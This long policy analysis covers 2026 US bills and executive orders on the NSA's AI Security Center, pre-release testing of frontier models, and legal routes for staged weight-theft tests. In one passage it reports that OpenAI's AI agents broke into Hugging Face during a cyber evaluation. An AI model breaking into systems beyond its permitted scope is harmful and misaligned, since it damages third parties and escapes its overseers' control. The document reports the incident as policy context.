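On July 20, 2026, two months after the Senate committee approved S. 4615, the House Intelligence Committee approved its own intelligence bill for fiscal 2027, H.R. 9624. In a summary released that day, the committee said the bill would "codify and expand" the role of the AI Security Center. The summary names no new function, deadline or budget for the center, and does not mention tests or how the center would deal with private developers. The committee released an unclassified text containing the bill's clauses with the summary. Judging from the summary alone, the House committee wants the center to do more, but not necessarily the same things the Senate committee wants.

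Neither bill appears to have had a floor vote by early December. Their best chance of becoming law was the NDAA for fiscal 2027, which Congress was still negotiating.

### How the center got into the House bill

The committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, introduced H.R. 9624 on July 9 as a short spending bill. According to the bill tracker BillTrack50, it authorized $591 million for the account that supports the director of national intelligence, $514 million for the CIA's retirement fund, and amounts for the agencies in a classified schedule. The tracker's summary of that version does not mention the center.

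The committee seems to have added the center to the bill, along with most of the bill's other policy, at its meeting on July 20. It met in private and approved the amended bill by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. CyberScoop's *House intel bill includes provisions on state and local threat intelligence* repeated the summary's description of the center, and Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* covered the bill's AI provisions without mentioning the center.

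Like the fiscal 2025 act, the introduced version of the bill had a clause saying that authorizing money does not authorize any intelligence activity that the law does not otherwise allow. If that clause is still in the bill, a bigger budget for the center would not by itself let the NSA test a developer's defenses by trying to break into its network.

### What "codify and expand" could mean

"Codify" is a puzzling word here, because the center has been in law since December 2024. The committee may have used it loosely, or it may have meant that the bill would make some of the center's current work a legal duty. For example, the center published guidance on securing AI systems before any law required it to, and a legal duty would make it harder for a director to stop that work.

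Third, the bill might move the center's provisions out of an annual defense act and into a permanent intelligence law, such as the National Security Act of 1947. This would not give the center any new power, but it would be a good time to correct the numbering errors in the Senate's Section 704 and decide where the center belongs after General Rudd's reorganization. Congress could also reconsider the clause that lets the director close the center from December 2027.

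"Expand" presumably means at least one new task. The House committee might have adopted the Senate's test-bed, revived parts of its own AI Security Playbook, or chosen something else. The committee sometimes tries again after losing a negotiation. For example, Federal News Network reported that this year's bill again includes provisions on open-source intelligence (intelligence from publicly available information), after last year's were left out of the final law. But the summary does not mention the playbook, which is weak evidence that the committee gave up on it.

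The word "expand" in the summary should not be read as permission for defense tests. Letting the NSA break into American companies, even at their invitation, would be a big change in what the agency does at home, and the committee would probably have described it more specifically if it had approved it. In any case, the NSA's powers would come from the bill's text, not the summary.

### Sharing, but with whom?

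Under a separate item in the summary, the bill would "strengthen requirements for greater information sharing on AI threats and safety". The item does not specify who would share information with whom, which matters a great deal to a developer.

The bill's effect on AI developers depends on who it requires to share information with whom. Suppose the FBI learns that a foreign intelligence service is paying an engineer at an AI company. If agencies must share with each other, the NSA would find out, but the company might not, so the requirement would do little for the company directly. If agencies must share with companies, the company could cut off the engineer's access to its model weights. If companies must share with the government, a company that caught the engineer first would have to report him, a duty that no other bill on the center has imposed so far.

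The Senate's pilot program is clearer on this point. The NSA could, but would not have to, pass intelligence to AI companies that serve the intelligence agencies or the Pentagon. If the House provision also covers companies, the word "requirements" suggests that it might be more binding. The word "safety" might also make it broader, since the Senate's pilot concerns foreign threats and a model can be unsafe without foreign involvement.

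The House bill contains a different pilot that could help negotiators improve the Senate's pilot. According to CyberScoop, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would choose one state to receive monthly briefings from several agencies on cyber threats. The unclassified briefings would have to be timely and specific enough to act on. After a year, the office would report on whether a wider program could work.

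A monthly schedule would fix the main weakness of the Senate's pilot, which leaves the NSA director free to share almost nothing. If he had to brief the participating developers every month, he could still withhold a particular secret, but he would have to meet them and explain why he had nothing to share. The House bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examine how security clearances get in the way of sharing with states. Many AI developers have the same problem, which is a reason to hold unclassified briefings.

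However, unclassified briefings leave out the most sensitive intelligence. A state official who hears that hackers are attacking water utilities can warn all of them, but an AI developer may need the name of one customer or employee, which is much harder to reveal without exposing the source.

### Money for models and a chief AI officer

The House committee also wants to "significantly" increase funding for the intelligence agencies to use frontier models in intelligence and cyber work. Federal News Network found no further details in the unclassified text. The money would help the agencies buy more from AI companies, and the summary includes no commitment to give any of it to the center.

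The funding could still affect who gets the center's help, because new contracts would make more developers eligible for the Senate's pilot.

The House bill would also create a chief AI officer for all the intelligence agencies, who would advise the director of national intelligence and lead the agencies' strategies for adopting AI. Avril Haines, the director under President Biden, had appointed someone to a similar role, but no law required it. The officer might help the center by telling agencies to consult it before buying a model. But the job is mostly about the government's own AI, and the summary doesn't mention any role for the officer in protecting developers.

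This proposal may conflict with the Senate's plans for the same office. S. 4615 would abolish various positions, councils and centers there, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. Some Republicans want to shrink the office considerably.

| | S. 4615, Senate | H.R. 9624, House committee's summary |
|---|---|---|
| New role for the center | Research test-bed and threat-sharing pilot | "Codify and expand", with no details |
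| Threat sharing | Permitted with AI companies that serve the government | Stronger requirements, with no parties named |
| Model tests | By researchers, if the developer agrees | Not mentioned |
| Defense tests | Not authorized | Not mentioned |
| Money | No public figure for the test-bed | More for agencies' use of frontier models |
| Committee vote | 14 to 3 | Voice vote |

### What the negotiators have to settle

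The test-bed is the hardest item to predict. Senate negotiators have twice accepted intelligence acts without it, and the House summary doesn't show that the House now supports it. If the objection was cost, a compromise could limit the test-bed to a few models in its first year. If House members objected to outside researchers working inside the NSA, the center's own staff could run the tests. Independent researchers would then lose access, but developers might be more willing to hand over unreleased models.

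The negotiators need to decide whether to keep the Senate's restriction of threat sharing to government suppliers. The restriction keeps the program small while the NSA learns how to run it, but it excludes developers that have valuable models and no federal contracts. A reasonable compromise would let the director admit any American developer whose models would be dangerous in foreign hands.

They also have to decide whether to require the NSA to share intelligence or only allow it to. A duty to share everything would be unworkable, because some intelligence would expose a source as soon as a company acted on it. But Congress could require the director to review relevant intelligence regularly and tell the intelligence committees how often he shared it and how often he refused.

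Legis1 (2026), a service that follows Congress, found that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, had lobbied on the legislation's AI and national security provisions. It also found that the security company CrowdStrike had lobbied on AI and cybersecurity. The lobbying disclosures show only the topics, so it is unclear whether either organization supported a larger role for the center.

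Other parts of the House bill could slow the negotiations. Democrats on the committee won three amendments on election security. One would withhold some of the national intelligence director's funding until Congress received overdue reports on the 2024 and 2026 elections. Another would require a public assessment of foreign threats to the 2026 midterms. Those elections took place on November 3, so the negotiators would at least have to rewrite that amendment. The center's provisions are less controversial, but they could be delayed too because they are in the same bill.

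### The defense bill as the way through

H.R. 9624 was still in committee in early September, according to the tracker PolicyRisk. Last year's timeline is a reason not to read too much into this slow progress. In 2025 the House committee did not formally report its bill until November 28, and a negotiated intelligence act became law 20 days later as Division F of the NDAA, as the text printed by the U.S. Congress shows.

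The defense bill has faced more opposition in 2026. The House passed its version on July 22 by 219 to 206, with only six Democrats in favor, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. MeriTalk's list of the main technology provisions includes a program for reporting flaws and incidents in the Defense Department's own AI, but it does not mention the intelligence bill. The House voted two days after the Intelligence Committee did, so there was little time to combine the two bills.

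Senate Democrats had already blocked debate on the defense bill on July 14, for reasons unrelated to the NSA. The motion to begin debate got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) attributed the vote to their opposition to the Trump administration's handling of the war with Iran. Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer also objected to the bill's overall cost.

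Congress can still pass a final law when debate is blocked in the Senate. In 2024 the armed services committees negotiated an NDAA even though the Senate had never passed its own version, and that law put the existing center into statute. Work on a final text was under way again by November 21, 2026, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Negotiations were still going on a week later, when Huber (2026), in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*, urged lawmakers to look harder at what the bill would buy.

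The main obstacle was money, because Congress had not yet agreed on spending totals and had until December 11 to prevent a government shutdown. Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, told reporters on November 17 that the NDAA and the defense spending bill would be resolved together, Defense Daily reported. Senate Republicans had proposed nearly $1.1 trillion for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. Trump wanted $1.5 trillion for defense and insisted on December 2 that his request could not be cut, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

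No compromise text seems to have been public at that point, so it was unclear whether the final NDAA would include an intelligence act and, if so, which provisions on the center would be included.

The spending dispute could weaken those provisions even if they pass. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warned of a growing risk that the Pentagon would operate all year under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly keeps funding at the previous year's level and usually prevents new programs from starting. The NSA could probably share warnings with its existing staff, but a test-bed needs computers and a subsidy for researchers, so it might have to wait.

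### If Congress runs out of time

If Congress passes neither intelligence bill before January 3, 2027, alone or as part of another law, the Senate's proposed pilot and test-bed and the House's proposed expansion of the center will expire. So will the stand-alone bills on the playbook and the security guidance. The center would keep its existing duties, including the Section 6601 guidance against theft. Developers could still ask the NSA for help, but the NSA would have no new obligation to provide it.

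The Senate report's instruction to write a strategy for briefing AI vendors never had legal force, so it would not expire in the same way. The FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center could write the strategy anyway to stay on good terms with the committee, but they would have less reason to hurry without a final act and an explanatory statement directing them to follow the committee's directions.

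Congress could also pass an intelligence act in time without the NDAA, by including it in whatever law it passes to keep the government open. It put the act for fiscal 2022 in a large spending law. Congress has also passed intelligence acts late. It enacted those for fiscal 2018 and 2019, together with the act for fiscal 2020, in the defense law of December 2019.

The provisions would have a good chance of returning in 2027. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and a projected 258 House seats, according to Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48*. Warner, who first proposed the test-bed, is therefore likely to chair the Senate Intelligence Committee again. Jim Himes of Connecticut, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, would be the obvious choice to chair it. But a new intelligence bill on the usual schedule would not become law until December 2027, the first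 month in which the NSA director could close the center.

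## The American AI Security Act of 2026: mandatory NSA review of new models

In June 2026 President Trump gave the NSA a leading role in a voluntary program in which developers can let the government test their most capable models before a wider release. The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced on November 10, would make this testing mandatory. Unlike the earlier bills, it would clearly let the NSA delay a release.

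### Voluntary access under the June order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, a few weeks after calling off the signing of an earlier draft. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the national cyber director, CISA and others. The order does not mention the AI Security Center, so the director can give the work to the center or any other part of the agency.

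The agencies also had to design a framework for access. A developer could ask the government whether a model in development qualified. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". A partner might be a power company that wants to find and fix weaknesses in its own software. The public might get the model much later than these partners. A rule of construction prevents agencies from treating this part of the order as authority for a mandatory license or approval process.

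The length of the window had been a major point of dispute. The rejected draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because developers could take part without delaying their releases. The administration had also considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, according to the Miami Herald.

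Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected that only the access is voluntary. He wrote that the NSA can use a secret benchmark to label a model "covered", and that the developer can neither see the benchmark nor contest the result. He describes the order correctly, but it attaches no legal consequences to the label. The label would matter much more if a law attached duties to it.

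The administration had finished the framework by August 3, according to PYMNTS's *White House Finalizes Voluntary AI Cybersecurity Testing Framework* (2026), which cited Reuters. That month the White House told major developers that the program would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). This is a serious gap because testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for any others. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a safeguard after release or cut off a dangerous customer, but it can't take back weights it has published.

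On August 27 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." He did not name any companies or say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* noted that "access" could mean, among other things, using a model through the company's own service or running a version on government computers. Kosiba may have meant getting good tools for the NSA's staff as much as testing models for danger.

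### The center's partnerships with developers

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued on June 5, gives the center a named role. Most of the memorandum concerns how the military and the intelligence agencies should adopt AI. But Section 4(c) gave the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director, "through the AI Security Center", 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships are meant to help secure the country's most advanced AI, including against distillation.

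The partnerships may include threat intelligence, help with vetting employees, joint security research, better physical and cyber security for data centers, and technical support like that given to military suppliers. In principle, the partnerships would solve much of the problem that AI companies without defense contracts have had with the Collaboration Center. They are also broader than the Senate's proposed pilot, which would exclude companies that do no government work. But the agencies only have to develop partnerships, and every kind of help listed is optional. The memorandum provides no money, and a later president could rescind it, as Trump used it to rescind its predecessor.

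The list also includes "joint AI red-team exercises", the closest thing in any of these texts to a test of defenses. The memorandum does not define the phrase. The word "AI" suggests attacks on a model, but the partnerships are meant to secure the technology, so the exercises could instead be attempts to break into a data center's building or network. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the clause as allowing "joint testing", which could mean either.

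This clause shows that the president is open to some kind of joint exercise, which is more than any of the bills do. A developer could reasonably ask under it for NSA staff to try to steal a dummy file from its servers. The agency's lawyers would still have to find a legal basis, because the memorandum requires agencies to act "consistent with applicable law" and cannot override the statutes that limit what the NSA does inside the United States.

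### What the bill would require

Gottheimer announced the American AI Security Act on September 18, nearly two months before he introduced it. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write regulations for "covered foundation models", in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks.

If Commerce based the threshold on the computing power used in training, a developer would know before training began whether the law applied. If Commerce used capability, as the June order does, the law would also cover a small model that was unusually good at hacking, but the developer might not find out that its model was covered until somebody tested it.

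Before releasing a covered model, or deploying one it had substantially modified, a developer would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would then look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* described the NSA's access as "full", but it is unclear whether that includes the weights. As with the test-bed proposed in 2024, having the weights would let the NSA test models more thoroughly but would create another copy that a foreign intelligence service could steal. The Congressional Research Service warned that even the model details agencies collect under the voluntary program could attract attackers.

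The NSA would have 30 days for each review and could extend it once by 30 days. Suppose a developer submits a model on March 1, and the NSA's testers get it to write a program that would shut down the pumps at a water utility. They recommend that the developer block such requests and sell the model only to customers whose identity it has checked. The developer would generally have to do both before releasing the model. If the testers needed more time, they could extend the review from March 31 to April 30. If they had not finished by then, the developer could release the model anyway.

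The word "recommendations" is therefore misleading. Requiring a developer to carry out the NSA's recommendations before it can sell its product is much like requiring a license, which the June order disclaims.

The right to deploy after a missed deadline protects developers from indefinite delay and gives the NSA a good reason to work quickly. But the models that are hardest to evaluate would be the most likely to still be under review at the deadline, and some of those could be the most dangerous. If the NSA were worried about this, it might send a long list of cautious recommendations on the last day. A better rule might let the commerce secretary hold back a particular model for a fixed period, with written reasons. It would also help to specify when the review period starts. If it started only when the NSA considered the paperwork complete, the agency could gain weeks by asking for more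 documents.

MeriTalk reports that the NSA would conduct the reviews, but its account does not mention the AI Security Center. An advantage of giving the job to the agency as a whole is that the duty would survive if the director closed the center. The director could also put the reviewers anywhere in the agency, including next to its hackers.

| | June order | June memorandum | American AI Security Act |
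|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts for the NSA | The director | The director, through the center | The NSA, with no mention of the center in MeriTalk's account |
| Developer's participation | Voluntary | Voluntary | Mandatory for covered models |
| Subject | Models' hacking ability | Security of advanced AI and data centers | Models' usefulness for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
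| Time limit | Up to 30 days of access | 120 days to develop partnerships | 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension |
| Power over a release | None | None | Developer must generally carry out the NSA's recommendations first |
| Defense tests | Not mentioned | Possibly, as "joint AI red-team exercises" | Not mentioned in MeriTalk's account |

### What the review would not check

MeriTalk and New Jersey 101.5 describe the review as a test of the model. Under the review they describe, the developer would not have to tell the NSA how it stores the weights, which employees can copy them, or whether anyone has broken into its network, and the NSA would not test the network's security by trying to break in.

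This omission would make the review less effective even for its intended purpose. In the example, the NSA cleared the model once the developer had blocked requests for help attacking water utilities and checked its customers' identities. Both safeguards work only while the model stays on the developer's servers. A foreign intelligence service that stole the weights could run the model on its own computers without them.

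The NSA might try to fix this by recommending that the developer guard the weights better before release. A dangerous test result would be a good reason to do so. But a review of a model's capabilities is a weak legal basis for instructions about security measures, and the developer could object that the NSA had exceeded its authority. If Congress wants the review to cover a developer's security, it should write that into the bill.

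The timing of the review is another problem. A developer may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and a spy could copy it at any point. Some accidents also happen before release. In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. According to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, a Politico report on Congressman Lieu's website, the incident spurred lawmakers to push for mandatory testing before deployment. But METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents had been taking part in a cyber evaluation, so a review just before release might have come too late to prevent the break-in.

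### The case for making it mandatory

On the day Trump signed the order, Gottheimer called it a step in the right direction but said that its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth" (Congressman Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He argued that Anthropic had shown with Mythos that responsible companies would work with the government, but that nobody could count on every company to do the same. He wanted a process that was mandatory but not bureaucratic.

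The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, has completed more than 40 pre-deployment evaluations of models under voluntary agreements, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Opponents of a mandate can cite this record to argue that a new law is unnecessary. The best answer is that a voluntary program is weakest when a developer has something to hide or is too far behind schedule to spare a month.

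The Congressional Research Service identified three possible gaps in the voluntary program. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, and the review might be too short to find the risks. A legal duty to take part would close only the first gap. The number of models covered would depend on the regulations that Commerce wrote, and the extension might help with the short review time.

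On November 17 Gottheimer added that private testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review, MeriTalk reported. Clearances matter because a private tester may be able to tell whether a model's method for attacking a power station works, but not whether hostile states already know it. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, had also asked Congress in June to make the reviews mandatory, according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (2026).

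Another argument for the bill is that even developers might prefer a review with a deadline to a sudden order to suspend access after their customers have come to depend on a product. Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking skills. But a new review would give developers more certainty only if it replaced such orders, and MeriTalk's description of the bill includes nothing that would limit the administration's existing powers.

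### Delay and capacity

The main objection is that reviews would slow American companies down. When Trump rejected the May draft, he said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. A review under the bill could last 60 days, twice the window in the June order and more than four times what some in the industry wanted. Gottheimer replies that his bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation" but about deploying it safely.

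A more specific reply is that developers already test a model before releasing it, and the NSA could review it at the same time. The review would then delay a release only if it took longer than the developer's own tests. This is convincing for a finished model but less so for one the developer keeps changing, because a substantial change late in the process might require a new review. If Commerce defined "substantial modification" broadly, a company that updated its model every month could have a version under review all year.

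The bill could also delay access for people who use new models for defense. Breaking Defense reported that Anthropic gave a preview of Mythos to 150 organizations so that they could fix flaws in their software before criminals found them. If such a preview counts as an initial release, defenders might have to wait two months. The June order is better on this point because it allows at most 30 days before trusted partners get the model. Commerce should exempt small releases to defenders or give them a much shorter review.

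It is also unclear whether the NSA could do the work. It has some of the best hackers in the world, but biology is not its field, and it would probably need help from other agencies to judge whether a model could assist someone with a biological weapon. It is also in the middle of a large reorganization. CAISI has much more experience testing models before deployment, but its own position is uncertain. In the *CAISI Letter* of June 26, 2026, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings.

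One solution would be for CAISI to run most of the tests and the NSA to run those that depend on classified knowledge. Other bills would give the main role to a different agency. One such proposal, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would give it to the Energy Department. Under Gottheimer's bill, a shortage of testers would hurt the public more than the developers, because developers could start selling a model even if its review ran late.

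### An intelligence agency as gatekeeper

Koopman's complaint about secret benchmarks would be much more serious under the bill. If the NSA told a developer with no cleared staff to remove a capability before release, and the reason was classified, the developer would have to change its product without knowing why and would have no good way to argue that the testers had made a mistake. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring an unclassified explanation and allowing an appeal to someone outside the NSA, but MeriTalk's account of the bill doesn't mention either measure.

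The NSA would also have a conflict of interest. Defense One cited a New York Times report that the agency was using Mythos both to test the defenses of American military networks and to evaluate how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. An agency with that job has an obvious use for every powerful model a month or two before its competitors get it. As with the Senate's test-bed, it might also be tempted to keep a flaw found during testing for its own spying. The June order at least requires limits on how the government uses the models it receives. A mandatory review needs such limits even more, because developers can't opt out.

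Some developers would also worry about retaliation. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax its restrictions on certain military uses of its models. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The NSA kept working with the company, so there is no reason to assume its testers would be unfair. Still, a developer in a dispute with the Pentagon would not want a Pentagon agency to decide when it could release its next model.

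Supporters can reply that no other agency knows as much about how foreign states attack computer networks, and that the deadline stops the NSA from blocking a model by doing nothing. These are good reasons to have the NSA test models, but weaker reasons to let it set the conditions for a release. The bill already has Commerce write the rules, and Commerce could also make the final decision after reading the NSA's findings. Developers would then argue their case to a civilian official, and the NSA would have a narrower job that it is better equipped to do.

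### The bill's prospects

The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and to the Intelligence Committee, where Gottheimer is a member. But he introduced it less than eight weeks before the end of the 119th Congress, which leaves hardly any time for hearings and votes, and the Intelligence Committee had already approved its annual bill in July. Negotiators could still add the text to the NDAA, but they are unlikely to put such a large new power into a defense law at the last minute.

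Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and the next day Trump dismissed calls from AI executives for a slowdown, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Gottheimer could reintroduce the bill in January 2027, when his party will control both chambers. He said on November 17 that the new Congress could act early on national security and critical infrastructure. Trump could still veto a mandate, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats would need the votes of at least 11 Republican senators and about 32 Republican representatives.

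## What each text would let the NSA do, and how far each got

The American AI Security Act is the only one of these proposals that would require developers to deal with the NSA. None of the proposals clearly authorizes anyone to test a developer's defenses.

In the table, "required" means the government would have to do something or set up a program for it, and "permitted" means it could choose to. A dash means no mention. "Study" means identifying weaknesses in developers' security or their technology. The entries for H.R. 9624 and the American AI Security Act are based on a committee summary and press accounts.

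| Text | Study | Guidance | Facility visits | Threat sharing | Model tests | Defense tests | Must developers take part? | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Act, S. 4230 (2024) | – | Required | – | – | Required test-bed | – | No | Sent to committee, expired |
| Senate intelligence bill for fiscal 2025, S. 4443 | – | Required | – | Permitted | Required test-bed | – | No | Approved in committee, partly enacted as Section 6504 |
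| Section 6504 | – | Required | – | – | – | – | No | Law, December 2024 |
| H.R. 3919 (2025) | Required | Required | Required | – | – | – | No | Sent to committee |
| Senate intelligence bill for fiscal 2026, S. 2342 | – | – | – | – | Required test-bed | – | No | Approved in committee, test-bed dropped |
| Section 411 of H.R. 5167 (2025) | Required | Required | Required | – | – | – | No | Approved in committee, partly enacted as Section 6601 |
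| S. 3202 (2025) | Required | Required | Required | Briefing materials required | – | – | No | Sent to committee |
| Section 6601 | Required | Required | – | Only through the guidance | Permitted, as collaboration | – | No | Law, December 2025 |
| S. 4615 (2026) | – | Required, based on model tests | – | Permitted, in a required pilot | Required test-bed | Outside the pilot's scope | No | Approved in committee |
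| H.R. 9624 (2026) | – | – | – | Stronger requirements, no parties named | – | – | Unclear | Approved in committee |
| June 2026 executive order | – | – | – | – | Required voluntary program | – | No | In force |
| June 2026 memorandum | – | – | – | Permitted | Possibly | Possibly, as "joint AI red-team exercises" | No | In force |
| American AI Security Act (2026) | – | – | – | – | Required | – | Yes | Sent to two committees |

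### A request to steal the weights

Suppose that in early 2027 a frontier developer puts a dummy file on the servers that hold its newest model's weights. It then writes to the NSA director, inviting the agency to steal the file within six weeks and listing the networks and buildings that the testers may enter.

None of the texts would require the director to accept. The June memorandum comes closest to permitting it, because he could call the attempt a joint red-team exercise with a willing company. His lawyers would still need to find authority for it in existing law.

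The pilot program in section 701 of S. 4615 could not include a test break-in at an AI developer, because it could only pass on intelligence and threat information. If the developer sold to the Pentagon, the pilot could at most give it intelligence for planning its own test. Section 704 does not mention break-ins, but it would let the AI Security Center offer the developer outside researchers who would try to manipulate its model. The test-beds in the Secure AI Act and the Senate's two earlier intelligence bills would also allow this.

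Section 6504 does not mention an attempted break-in either, and its clause on "other functions" is probably too vague to authorize one. Under that section, the center could send the developer its published guidance. Section 6601 also does not mention break-ins, but it would let the center collaborate on a test of the model, or perhaps of a replica of the storage system.

H.R. 3919, Section 411 and S. 3202 would each let NSA staff visit AI developers' servers and ask who has access to them, but none of the three mentions testing the servers' security by trying to break in. H.R. 3919 does not rule out such a test. Its rule of construction only prevents one paragraph from authorizing regulation or enforcement, and a test done at the developer's request is neither.

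Under the June executive order and the American AI Security Act, the NSA would examine what a model can do. The act would require the developer to submit the real model for review whether or not anyone tried to steal the dummy file. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) summary of H.R. 9624 mentions no tests.

If the NSA already has the power to accept the invitation, none of these texts removes it. Section 701 limits only what happens inside the pilot.

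### What existing law allows

The obvious legal obstacle is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Act makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" and lets many victims sue. The owner's permission removes most of the problem. Private security firms break into their clients' networks every day under contracts that list the systems, dates and methods the client has approved.

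The act also exempts any "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a US intelligence agency. This protects NSA staff from prosecution for authorized work, but the authority for that work must come from elsewhere. The exception alone would therefore not let the NSA test a developer's systems without consent, and the agency would hardly need it if the developer consented.

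The harder question is whether testing an AI company is part of the NSA's job. A federal agency needs legal authority for what it does and can spend money only for the purposes Congress approved. Executive Order 12333, which has divided work among the intelligence agencies since 1981, sets out the NSA's two missions, and a staged theft from an American company's commercial servers fits neither.

Developers that do classified work are an exception. If a developer runs its model for the Pentagon on a classified network, that network is a national security system even if the developer operates it, and the NSA has a much better claim to test it. But the commercial servers may hold identical weights, and a successful defense of the classified copy would not show that a thief couldn't steal the commercial one.

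Developers with Pentagon contracts may also be able to get a simpler test. Since 2024 the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center has offered military suppliers free automated penetration testing, using software from the security company Horizon3.ai. The software looks for weaknesses in a supplier's network and tries to exploit them one after another, as an intruder would. It might find an old password on one machine, use it to log in to a second, and reach the company's files. The supplier then gets a list of what to fix.

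The NSA already provides this defense test without any of the new bills, but it mostly helps small manufacturers that could not afford their own testers. A frontier developer can buy the same software. The program does not have the NSA's best hackers try to trick an engineer, and it is not open to a developer with no defense business.

That developer has two other routes. The first is to ask CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, which federal law allows to give technical help to private organizations on request. CISA already tests organizations' defenses. In 2023 it described how its red team, at the request of a large critical infrastructure organization, had used fake emails to get into the network and moved between several sites without the organization noticing. CISA could run the developer's test and borrow a few NSA testers, because Executive Order 12333 lets an intelligence agency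 lend expert staff to another department if the lending agency's general counsel approves each case.

The second route is a cooperative research and development agreement, under which a federal laboratory and a company do research together. The NSA has signed many of these. An exercise to learn which storage designs best resist a skilled thief might qualify as research, but a routine check of one company's security probably would not.

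There is some precedent for the NSA helping a technology company that fell outside its usual missions. In February 2010 The Washington Post reported that Google was arranging to get the agency's help after hackers in China broke into Google's network. The public never learned what the NSA did, if anything. A privacy group sued for records, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2012 that the agency could refuse to confirm or deny any relationship with Google.

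A single, carefully limited test therefore probably doesn't need a new statute, especially if CISA leads it, but a regular program open to every frontier developer would. NSA lawyers have good reason to be cautious about a break-in at an American company, and each of these routes requires them to approve an unusual case. If Congress clearly authorized the tests, the lawyers would not have to argue over whether they were legal. Congress could also set conditions, which matter because the developer's consent leaves many questions unsettled.

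### What consent does not settle

Even if a developer consents to a test, someone must pay for it. Six weeks of work by people who can imitate a foreign intelligence service is expensive, mainly because they would otherwise be breaking into foreign networks. The developer may be able to afford it, but it generally can't simply pay the NSA, because an agency must turn over money it receives to the Treasury unless Congress has provided otherwise. A cooperative research agreement is one exception. Section 704 of S. 4615 would let the center charge other federal agencies for using the test-bed, but the Senate Intelligence Committee included no similar arrangement for developers.

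Testing could also cause damage, such as crashing a storage system and losing the developer three weeks of a training run. The developer could agree in advance not to sue, but it couldn't waive the claims of customers whose service went down. The government couldn't promise to cover all such losses either, because federal law generally forbids agencies to take on open-ended debts. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States over some negligent acts by its employees, but it excludes claims over many decisions that involve policy judgment.

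Even a test that goes well creates legal risk, because it leaves the developer with a written account of how to steal its weights. If a real thief uses the same path a year later, before the developer has closed it, investors' lawyers will ask for the report. A statute could protect test reports from use in lawsuits, but this would also protect a company that read the report and did nothing. It would be better to limit the protection to, say, six months, so that the developer has time to fix what the testers found.

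The developer also can't give permission on behalf of other people and companies. Large cloud companies usually let customers attack the machines they rent, but not the underlying systems they share with other customers. A foreign state would ignore that limit, and the shared systems may be its best way in. The test would therefore miss part of the real risk unless the cloud company agreed to take part.

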